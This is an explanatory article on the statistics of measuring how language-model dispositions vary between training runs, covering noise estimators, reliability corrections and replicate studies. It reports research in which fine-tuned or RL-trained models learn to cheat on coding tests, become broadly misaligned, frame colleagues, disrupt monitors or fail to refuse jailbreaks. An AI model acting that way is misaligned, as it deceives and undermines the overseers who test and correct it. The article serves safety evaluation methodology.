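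*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the error from generating different answers, from data noise, the error from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the data noise that remains in the difference between their scores is the interaction. Wang criticizes the common practice of repeating an evaluation on the same questions and reporting the spread of scores as the only error, which omits data noise.

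The choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose the 1,000 responses per run in the five-run example came from 50 prompts with 20 responses each. Suppose also that a run's rate on a single prompt typically differs by 5 points from what its overall shift and the prompt's difficulty would predict. This interaction between run and prompt then contributes 5/√50, or 0.71 points, to the spread. The between-run standard deviation is at least 1.17 points on those 50 prompts and about 0.93 over the population they represent. The 1.17 is a lower bound because the binomial formula slightly overstates response noise when prompts differ in difficulty. Using more prompts would reduce the 0.71 points, but collecting more responses to the same prompts would not.

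To measure the interaction between run and prompt, researchers need at least two responses per prompt from each run. With only one, a surprising response could reflect the run's weakness on that prompt or just an unlikely draw. *Ask Which, Not How Good* repeats every measurement three times for this reason. However, researchers who only want to measure the overall shift can remove both kinds of noise without separating them.

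### Jordan's estimator

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to do this for image classifiers. The question was whether a network that scores well because of a lucky seed is really better or has only been lucky on the particular images in the test set. The estimator of the variance in true error rates across runs is

σ̂² = *N*/(*N*−1) × [*V* − (1/*N*²) Σ *v*ᵢ]

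Here *N* is the number of test examples, *V* is the variance across runs of the test-set error rate, and *v*ᵢ is the variance across runs of the error on example *i*. If a fraction ε of runs get that example wrong, *v*ᵢ is ε(1−ε). If errors on different examples were independent, the variance of the test-set error rate would be the sum of the *v*ᵢ divided by *N*². Subtracting this from *V* leaves the part due to covariance between errors on different examples. The factor *N*/(*N*−1) corrects for the *N* pairs, out of *N*², that match an example with itself.

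The result equals the average covariance between errors on two different examples. This makes sense as a measure of real quality, because a run that is worse overall will make more errors on unrelated examples at the same time, while bad luck on one image doesn't carry over to the next. (Jordan's appendix gives a version in terms of covariances that counts each pair twice, so anyone using that formula should halve it.)

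The proof does not depend on the kind of error, so the estimator also works for dispositions, with the measured rate on each prompt in place of the error. Response noise is independent across prompts, so it drops out of the covariances, and one response per prompt from each run is enough. The prompts must be drawn independently. If 50 of them share a template, a run's unusual behavior on that template will look like an overall shift, so it is safer to average covariances only over pairs of prompts from different templates.

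Jordan trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With the longest training, 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs. If errors on different images had been independent, it would have been 0.145. The small excess implies that accuracy on the underlying distribution of images had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so nearly all the observed spread was sampling noise from the finite test set. The binomial formula would have overestimated the test-set variance by a factor of about 2.5.

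A simpler check gave a consistent result. Jordan split the test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, the standard deviation across 1,000 runs was 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 points on the underlying distribution.

There were clear exceptions, in which runs did differ on the underlying distribution. CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points on that distribution after only four passes through the data. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, a procedure already known to be unstable, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

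The third exception was test data unlike the training data. The ImageNet networks that barely differed on ordinary photographs had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.26 points on three collections of sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. A network's performance on one of these collections was also a poor predictor of its performance on the others. The strongest correlation, between two collections that both contain many sketches, had an R² of 0.14.

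The raw spread of test scores across runs can hide a change in how much the runs actually differ. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance on the underlying distribution grew fivefold.

Dispositions may resemble the exceptions more than the rule, though this is an inference because Jordan measured only classification accuracy. Developers often shape dispositions through short fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. Safety suites also deliberately use unusual situations, such as jailbreaks or an agent that finds an unguarded password, and these may be as far from the training data as sketches are from photographs. In these situations, replicates don't always share a common target, whereas with accuracy they do. But a behavior that developers train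 directly on similar prompts, such as refusing plainly harmful requests, might be as stable as accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Researchers who can't afford replicate runs can use late checkpoints from a single run to estimate which benchmarks are noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter language models, changing only the initial weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. The variation between these runs correlated strongly with the variation between late checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). But the study covered knowledge, mathematics and coding benchmarks, not behavioral dispositions. Researchers also can't tell from one run's checkpoints whether another run would have settled into a different pattern of behavior.

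### Comparing per-prompt profiles

Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, found that some small image classifiers had similar accuracy and made mostly the same decisions but differed in confidence. For dispositions, a natural way to look beyond the average is to correlate two models' per-prompt results. The correlation is high when both models have trouble with the same prompts.

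Sampling noise lowers this correlation because it adds independent random scatter to each profile, so even two identical models will correlate at less than 1. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction that divides the measured correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the share of its variance across prompts that reflects real differences between prompts rather than noise.

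Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the data. Suppose models A and B each give 20 responses to every prompt, and their measured profiles correlate at 0.72. The steps are:

1. For each model, calculate one profile from the odd-numbered responses and another from the even-numbered ones. Say that the two halves correlate at 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.
2. These figures describe profiles based on 10 responses per prompt, so convert them to 20 with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1+*r*). This gives reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.82.
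3. Divide 0.72 by √(0.89 × 0.82), which is about 0.86. The corrected correlation is 0.84.

Here, sampling noise accounts for about 0.12 of the apparent disagreement, and the remaining gap between 0.84 and 1 reflects real differences in which prompts cause trouble for each run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of 150 safety-trained models, uses this procedure with 20 responses per prompt.

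Reliability depends on the intraclass correlation between responses to the same prompt. If that correlation is 0.3, five responses per prompt give a reliability of 0.68 and 20 give 0.90. A high correlation makes repeated responses less useful for estimating an average, but it makes profiles easier to measure.

The correction is unreliable for rare behaviors. Nearly every prompt will show zero events, so the reliability will be close to zero, and dividing by it can produce extreme values, including correlations above 1. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so a model that misbehaves exactly half as often as another on every prompt will correlate with it perfectly. Finally, the method assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If one judge mislabels both models' responses to the same prompts, the mistakes look like real agreement, and splitting the responses in half will not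 reveal them.

### Measuring the same model twice

All these corrections rely on assumptions about the noise. A null test checks these assumptions by measuring the same model twice. Both sets of responses come from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is. Any differences that still appear show the noise floor. The test cannot detect a constant bias, because a judge that mislabels every refusal will make the same mistake both times.

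In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) developed this test for methods that make models cheaper to run. On 220 prompts, two samples from one model differed by 0.05 on a seven-point quality scale, with a 95% interval that included zero. A second test used a faster way of generating text that, in theory, leaves the probability of every response unchanged, so any difference pointed to a software fault. It found two such faults.

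A baseline needs more than one sample per prompt. When the same work compared every modified version with a single baseline response per prompt, an unusually good or bad baseline response shifted all the versions' scores at once, and those scores correlated at 0.49. Averaging two baseline responses reduced the correlation to 0.12. Researchers who compare several new runs with one old model face the same problem, because an error in measuring the old model can look like a change that all the new runs share.

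In October 2026, Kaplan adapted the method to detect changes in disposition. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, and then measured how often each version turned down unneeded resources or power (the "self-interest" measure), accepted oversight, and refused harmful requests.

Each of 40 configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the signed differences averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one configuration for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

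Kaplan defines the instrument's resolution as the smallest change it would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. In comparisons that showed little or no change, it was:

| Model | Self-interest (points) | Oversight (points) | Harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

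Small changes are easiest to detect in Qwen with reasoning on, because it gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. They are hardest to detect on harmful requests, where the test had only 35 questions, each in one wording. A 10-point drop in the refusal rate would probably go unnoticed. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise on self-interest, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest.

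The null test also covers only the conditions under which researchers repeat the measurement. The unmodified Qwen model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which two samples from one server would not reveal. Turning reasoning on or off mattered far more. A version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the version trained only on correct ones when reasoning was on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower on self-interest with reasoning off.

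A null test on one model also leaves out the effect of retraining. Kaplan trained most versions only once, but ran three a second time with a different seed. Self-interest dropped by 1.2 and 2.3 points in the two runs for Qwen at 75% harmful answers, 12.1 and 12.4 for Qwen at 100%, and 30.6 and 25.3 for Llama at 100%. Kaplan describes each pair as agreeing within its intervals, but these comparisons could easily miss a between-run standard deviation of several points.

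Readings of the models' internal activations gave a clearer signal. Changing the prompts moved those readings by 1% to 3% of the full effect of harmful training, while changing the training seed moved some of them by about 20%. An error bar based only on prompts would have been several times too narrow for any claim about the training recipe.

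## How much do dispositions vary between runs of the same recipe?

Few researchers have trained enough replicates to measure how much dispositions vary between runs, because each replicate costs as much as the first run. The most detailed evidence comes from the 150 small safety-trained models that Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

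### Refusals in 150 models

The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection with three one-billion-parameter pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 harmful requests from every model and had a judge label the refusals, producing a profile of non-refusal rates for each model.

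They correlated the profiles of every pair of models, using Spearman's correction to remove sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Retraining on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The requests a model fails to refuse therefore depend much more on its pretraining run than on which of these datasets it was trained on. In smaller models trained with one of the recipes, retraining lowered the correlation slightly more, by 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million. Using different safety data barely changed the drop.

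The profiles are distinctive enough to show which models came from the same pretraining run. Given one model's profile, Chang and colleagues could always pick out the other model from its run among 75 candidates, and with just 50 random prompts they could do so 98% of the time. They could identify the data recipe of an unfamiliar run for only 24 of 50 models.

But a correlation of 0.811 is still high. On the tenth of requests that one model refused least, another run of the same recipe had a non-refusal rate only about 7% lower than the first model's.

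The pattern is different for average non-refusal rates, where the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are too wide to say for certain that the recipe matters more than the run. By the central estimates, though, about half of the variance comes from chance differences between runs and seeds.

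These two results are compatible. A run's peculiarities on individual requests largely cancel out over thousands of requests, leaving its overall tendency to refuse, which the data influence more. Correlations also don't depend on the overall level of refusal, so reordering the safety training can make a model refuse more often across all requests while barely lowering the correlations.

With one model per recipe, the estimate of a recipe's average rate has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across recipes. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order they got from all six models per recipe. The real error rate is probably a little higher, because the six models included the one being tested. Three pretraining runs per recipe, with one post-training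 seed each, would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

Retraining with the same seed does not reproduce a model's profile. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same seed, initial weights and data order. Models built on different runs from this seed had profiles that correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models that share a run. The two repeats also used the same hardware and software, so they could differ only because graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order, yet their profiles correlated at just 0.851. The resulting tiny rounding differences seem to be enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

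Two further runs each took their initial weights from one earlier run and their data order from another. Sharing either one made no detectable difference (0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for runs that shared neither). These tests cover a single recipe, and their intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs. Still, they suggest that "variation between seeds" is a slightly misleading name, because repeating a run with the same seed produces nearly as much variation as changing the seed.

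The experiment has two main limits: its models are far smaller than the ones most people use and were trained without reinforcement learning, and its main judge misses many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while an audit of its labels suggests 28%. A judge that repeats its mistakes on similar responses could make models from one run look more alike than they are.

To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. Using their labels, sharing a run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same responses. The effect is therefore not just a product of the judge, but its size is less certain than the narrow intervals in the table suggest.

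### Fine-tuning one base model several times

Replicates require less compute when researchers repeat only the last stage of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related content. They trained each model-dataset pair with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

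Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every pairing, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Part of that 9-point range is probably sampling noise. With one response to each of 440 requests, the binomial standard error is about 2 points, and five identical models would typically span up to 4.6 points. The range is also the widest among many checkpoints, and such extremes are usually partly luck. But scores still varied between seeds when the models always output their most likely next token, which removes the noise from sampling responses.

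In the same experiment, the Llama models were more harmful on average over five seeds when they sampled their responses more randomly. But the ranges overlapped so much that Fraser and colleagues think researchers with only one seed might have reached a different conclusion.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and scored 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, did. Some bias scores hardly changed, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Three seeds are too few to measure the variance of any one bias well, and the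 comparison with MMLU does not subtract sampling noise.

The researchers then swapped the fine-tuning datasets between the two base models. The resulting bias patterns grouped more by base model than by fine-tuning data, as did those of Llama 2 and Mistral versions that other people had fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, which agrees with the finding that models built on the same pretraining run refuse the same requests. But they had only one run of each base model, so they cannot tell whether a bias comes from the pretraining data, the architecture or randomness in that run.

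An older result suggests that random differences between runs can matter a great deal. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the early language model BERT 25 times, with different initial weights and data orders. They measured gender bias as the correlation between how each version interpreted pronouns and the real gender balance of 60 occupations. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining runs, while accuracy on the same sentences stayed at 62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points. Further training to reduce the bias lowered the correlation by 0.16 on average, far less than the gap between the most and least biased runs. With only 60 occupations, the range must include some noise, but the researchers trained five pronoun classifiers on each version of BERT and attribute a large part of the variation to pretraining.

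Changing the seed can also affect whether researchers detect an effect. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in 12 open models with two seeds each, comparing every model with a control trained on secure code. They found significant misalignment with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three more.

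This count may overstate the inconsistency, because a significant result and a non-significant one can differ only slightly. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted by 1.34 points on a ten-point scale with one seed (not significant) and by 2.29 with the other (significant). Timing may also explain some of the variation. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If the onset can vary that much, stopping training at a fixed step may end one replicate before the change and another after it.

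### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model's own samples determine what it learns next, so there is more reason to expect runs to diverge. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. To test whether the content of the model's written reasoning affects its decision, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, and counted how often the decision changed. If filler changes more decisions than cutting does, the first half of the reasoning must have some effect on the decision.

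Their "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that filler changed minus the share that cutting changed. It was +0.126 before reinforcement learning. They then trained three runs with each of two rewards:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for depending on reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

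With the first reward, the effect changed sign between seeds. Each of the three results was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher who had trained only seed 2 could have reported the opposite of the effect found with seed 3. The *p*-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each run, while the standard deviation across the three runs is 0.09. Sampling noise therefore explains only about 5% of the variance between runs.

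The means for the two rewards differ by 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054 across runs. Mendi and Bent conclude that the unit of analysis for comparing rewards should be the run, not the test item.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI had a similar experience with cheating in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They tried to reproduce in open models an Anthropic finding that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned in other ways. In one version of the experiment, they trained four models with two seeds each. Whether a model learned to cheat was consistent across seeds: both Olmo models did with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either.

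The misalignment that followed was less consistent. The team found some egregious examples, but rates were not high in every run. On the Frame Colleague evaluation, Olmo 7B was misaligned 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other. Even with only 100 responses per model, that gap would be nearly four standard errors. On Monitor Disruption, the second seed had the higher rate, at 10% against 4%. The averages over all the evaluations differ much less, at 12.8% and 10.0%. Golechha and colleagues chose most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked, so some of the differences between runs may come from the choice of checkpoint.

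### Outcomes that fall into two clusters

Some recipes produce distinct clusters of runs, which a mean and a standard deviation describe badly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The chance of success rose gradually with model size. A researcher with one run per size could still see a sudden jump in ability, at the first size where the run happened to land in the successful group.

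The same thing happened with a real language model. To imitate independent runs with less compute, the researchers replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained it further on different mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mix. With 5% questions, most of the models scored near zero because they could not handle the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

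The clusters did not come from marking each answer simply right or wrong, because a continuous measure of error also had two peaks.

These experiments measured capabilities, and replacing whole layers is a cruder intervention than changing a seed. But the failing Qwen models lacked the tendency to answer in a given format, which is fairly close to a disposition. Reinforcement learning could also produce clusters if the model learns to cheat in some runs but not in others.

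Suppose a share *q* of a recipe's runs has a high rate *b* and the rest have a low rate *a*. The mean rate is *a* + *q*(*b*−*a*), and the between-run variance is *q*(1−*q*)(*b*−*a*)² plus any variance within the two groups. If 20% of runs deceive users in 60% of responses and the others in 2%, the mean is 13.6% and the standard deviation is 23 percentage points, though no run has a rate near 13.6%.

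Three replicates would all come from the low cluster 51% of the time, and the researchers would then report a rate of about 2% with hardly any variation between runs. A new recipe could also raise the mean by sending more runs into the bad cluster or by making that cluster worse, and the mean alone would not show which had happened.

Nobody knows how common such clusters are for dispositions. Most of the disposition studies above have two to six models per recipe, which is too few to distinguish two clusters from one wide cluster.

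### Evidence for stability

In other experiments, replicates behaved much alike. The broadest, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different initial weights and data orders. Accuracy on standard tasks was generally consistent across runs of the same size, much as Jordan found for image classifiers. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss, so developers would have had some warning.

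Individual answers were less consistent between runs than the averages were. Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means identical answers.

Gender bias scores also varied widely between these runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, whereas Sellam and colleagues treat the spread in BERT as largely real. Both could be right, since they used different models and tests.

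Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to produce different outcomes by varying the learning schedule (how the learning rate falls or cycles during training) and did not succeed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, and looked for a schedule that let the model learn the advice just as well while staying better aligned on other subjects. They measured the largest gap in alignment between two runs in which the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss. This gap shrank steadily as they collected more evaluation data, as expected if it were mostly sampling noise.

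The result suggests that average misalignment depends mainly on how much the model has learned from the bad data. But it covers only one model and one dataset, and concerns the learning schedule, not the seed. It also compares only average scores, so it would not reveal runs that were equally misaligned in different ways. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are less consistent with this explanation, because misalignment in Qwen3-235B appeared only after the model had learned 97% of the coding task with one seed, but after 75% with the other.

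Stability may depend on how directly training targets a behavior. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration with three seeds:

| Seed | Average test score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
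| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

Every training example for this configuration contained reasoning in Greek, and all three runs learned to reason in Greek, which the base models did not do on any of 1,000 questions. How often a model left out the requested final line varied more than tenfold between runs. Behavior shown in every training example may be stable across runs while other behavior varies, but three runs of one configuration are weak evidence for a general rule.

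The 7.7-point range in test scores was also larger than any effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. Before they ran this check, they had spent several weeks building five new datasets to fix what they thought was a data problem.

### Studies with one seed

Researchers often skip replicates because of the computing power they require. A recent example is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers EMERGE, a benchmark of emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviors, such as deception and sycophancy. They trained each of the 104 combinations with a single seed. They computed their intervals by resampling the test items, and they state that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds.

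The narrow intervals can make small gaps look more certain than they are. EMERGE ranks Gemma-3-12B, with an overall score of 0.220 (interval 0.213 to 0.225), as clearly less susceptible than Qwen3-8B, at 0.236, where 1 is the worst possible score. Each score is an average over 13 fine-tuned versions, which evens out some of the variation between seeds. But if a new seed typically moved a single version's score by 0.05, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is more than the 0.016 gap. Seed variation of that size could not explain the much larger gap between the two most susceptible models, at 0.565 and 0.306. Scores for individual combinations are not averaged in this way, so seeds affect them more.

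For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. The shared seed does not rule out training randomness as an explanation for a difference between a model and its control, although they argue that it does. Different answers change the weights differently from the first batch onward, and chance can then affect the two runs differently. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiments, even runs with the same seed and data ended up with clearly different profiles. A shared seed may remove more of the variation in fine-tuning, where both runs start from the same base model, but measuring how much would take replicates.

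## How many runs does each condition need?

The number of runs each condition needs depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ, which cannot be estimated from one seed per condition. For illustration, we can use the earlier five-run example on sampling noise, which had a mean rate of 2.6%, a between-run standard deviation of 1.17 percentage points and 1,000 responses per run.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

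Suppose researchers train two models with this recipe and test whether their rates differ, counting every response as an independent observation. Sampling noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.71 points, so the test counts any gap above 1.39 points as significant. But the models' true rates also differ, which raises the standard deviation of the gap to 1.80 points. By the normal approximation, about 44% of pairs trained with the same recipe will therefore differ "significantly".

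Collecting more responses makes this worse, and the figure rises to 79% with 10,000 responses per model. The test correctly detects a difference between the two models, but it is a mistake to interpret that as a difference between recipes.

Rankings of attacks have the same problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares 91 jailbreak templates, which are standard text placed around a harmful request. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a second model built on the same pretraining run, but 25.3% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data. The most effective template was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A red team with only one model cannot detect this variation in its own data.

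Kirouane and Petrocheilos noticed that in all their comparisons they had assumed, without testing it, that training with recipe A a second time would give the same score. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

Repeated evaluations and neighboring checkpoints don't add runs either. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on false facts, counts repeated evaluations of a model as measurements within one training run, not as independent replications.

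### A formula for the number of runs

Let *B* be the between-run variance, *W* the variance of a single response, *n* the number of responses per run and *d* the difference that researchers want to detect. One run's measured rate has variance *B* + *W*/*n*, so the difference between the averages of two conditions with *k* runs each has variance 2(*B* + *W*/*n*)/*k*. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for *k* gives

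*k* = 15.7(*B* + *W*/*n*)/*d*²

In the example, *B* is 1.37 squared points and *W*/*n* is 0.25. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 26 runs per condition. With unlimited responses it would still take about 22, because more responses shrink *W*/*n* but not *B*. Detecting a 2.6-point difference, which would double the rate, takes about 4 runs per condition.

That last number is too low because the formula assumes the spread between runs is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few runs, so a t-test requires a larger difference to reach significance. Four runs per condition would give about 67% power, and reaching 80% takes 5 or 6. The formula also assumes that both recipes are equally variable. If doubling the rate also doubled the between-run standard deviation, each condition would need about 9 runs instead of 4.

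*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies the same formula to speech models to calculate how many seeds are needed to detect a change in the performance gap between groups of speakers. The number ranges from 1 to 94 per configuration, depending on the group and the measure. The study also finds that two single runs must differ by 2.77 standard deviations before the difference exceeds ordinary variation between seeds. In the 2.6% example, that threshold is 3.5 percentage points, so a new recipe could eliminate the behavior entirely without reaching it.

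### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

A permutation test needs no assumption about how runs spread around their mean. If the choice of recipe made no difference, the labels on the runs would be arbitrary. Researchers therefore calculate the difference in means for every possible way of dividing the runs into two groups, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. The real division always counts toward that share. When the groups are equal in size, so does its mirror image, which puts a floor under the p-value:

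| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per condition, the result can never be significant at the 5% level, even if one recipe's models always cheat and the other's never do. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each and reports the worst run of one minus the best run of the other. A positive difference means the two groups don't overlap. This is the clearest ordering six runs can show, but its p-value is still 0.10.

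The smallest possible p-value is larger when runs are paired. If each run in one condition shares a base model with a run in the other, the permutation test can swap labels only within pairs. With k pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value is then 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six.

A t-test can give a much lower p-value than a permutation test on the same data. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trained each of four model designs with three seeds. A one-sided t-test on a gap of 0.015 in prediction error between two of the designs gave p = 0.0017, while a one-sided permutation test could not have gone below 0.05. The difference comes entirely from the t-test's assumption that results across runs are normally distributed. That assumption is fair for prediction error but risky for a disposition on which runs might split into clusters.

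### A case with four and five runs

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a real comparison at this scale. In inoculation prompting, a known remedy for the misalignment that reward hacking can cause, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then applied reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Each final model's score is the average of ten measures of misalignment, such as how often it framed a colleague for a violation.

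One experiment compared four reinforcement-learning runs that followed document training with five that did not. The runs with document training were more misaligned, the opposite of the intended effect, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. Comparing the document-trained runs with five inoculation-prompted runs gave the same p-value. Document training had already raised misalignment on one evaluation before any reinforcement learning, and without that evaluation the two p-values were 0.016 and 0.024.

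A p-value of 0.008 is the lowest these runs could produce, and it would have been the same if the groups had been 0.3 apart instead of 0.01. Judging the size of the effect requires an interval. In their main chart, Jose and Stastny calculate intervals by resampling evaluation results pooled across runs. They warn in their appendix that this can understate the variation between runs, and they add intervals calculated by resampling the runs themselves, along with a dot for every run.

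Four scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 have a standard deviation of at least 0.07, wherever the middle two lie, so a t-based 95% interval for their mean extends at least 0.12 in each direction. An interval from pooled responses would keep shrinking as evaluators asked the same four models more questions, even though the extra answers would not show how a fifth model would score.

All four runs seem to start from the same document-trained model, so they replicate the reinforcement learning but not the document training. The result is therefore good evidence that this document-trained model ends up more misaligned than the original, but weaker evidence that training on such documents generally has this effect.

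### Choosing a test when runs are few

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked through these problems before language models made repeated training runs expensive. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running task. A t-test (p = 0.031) and a bootstrap interval both showed a significant difference, even though the two sets came from the same algorithm.

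The following year, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated several tests on normal, skewed and two-cluster distributions. They recommend Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in means by a standard error that lets the two conditions have different variances. With normally distributed runs, its power was:

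| Runs per condition | Difference of 0.5 standard deviations | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

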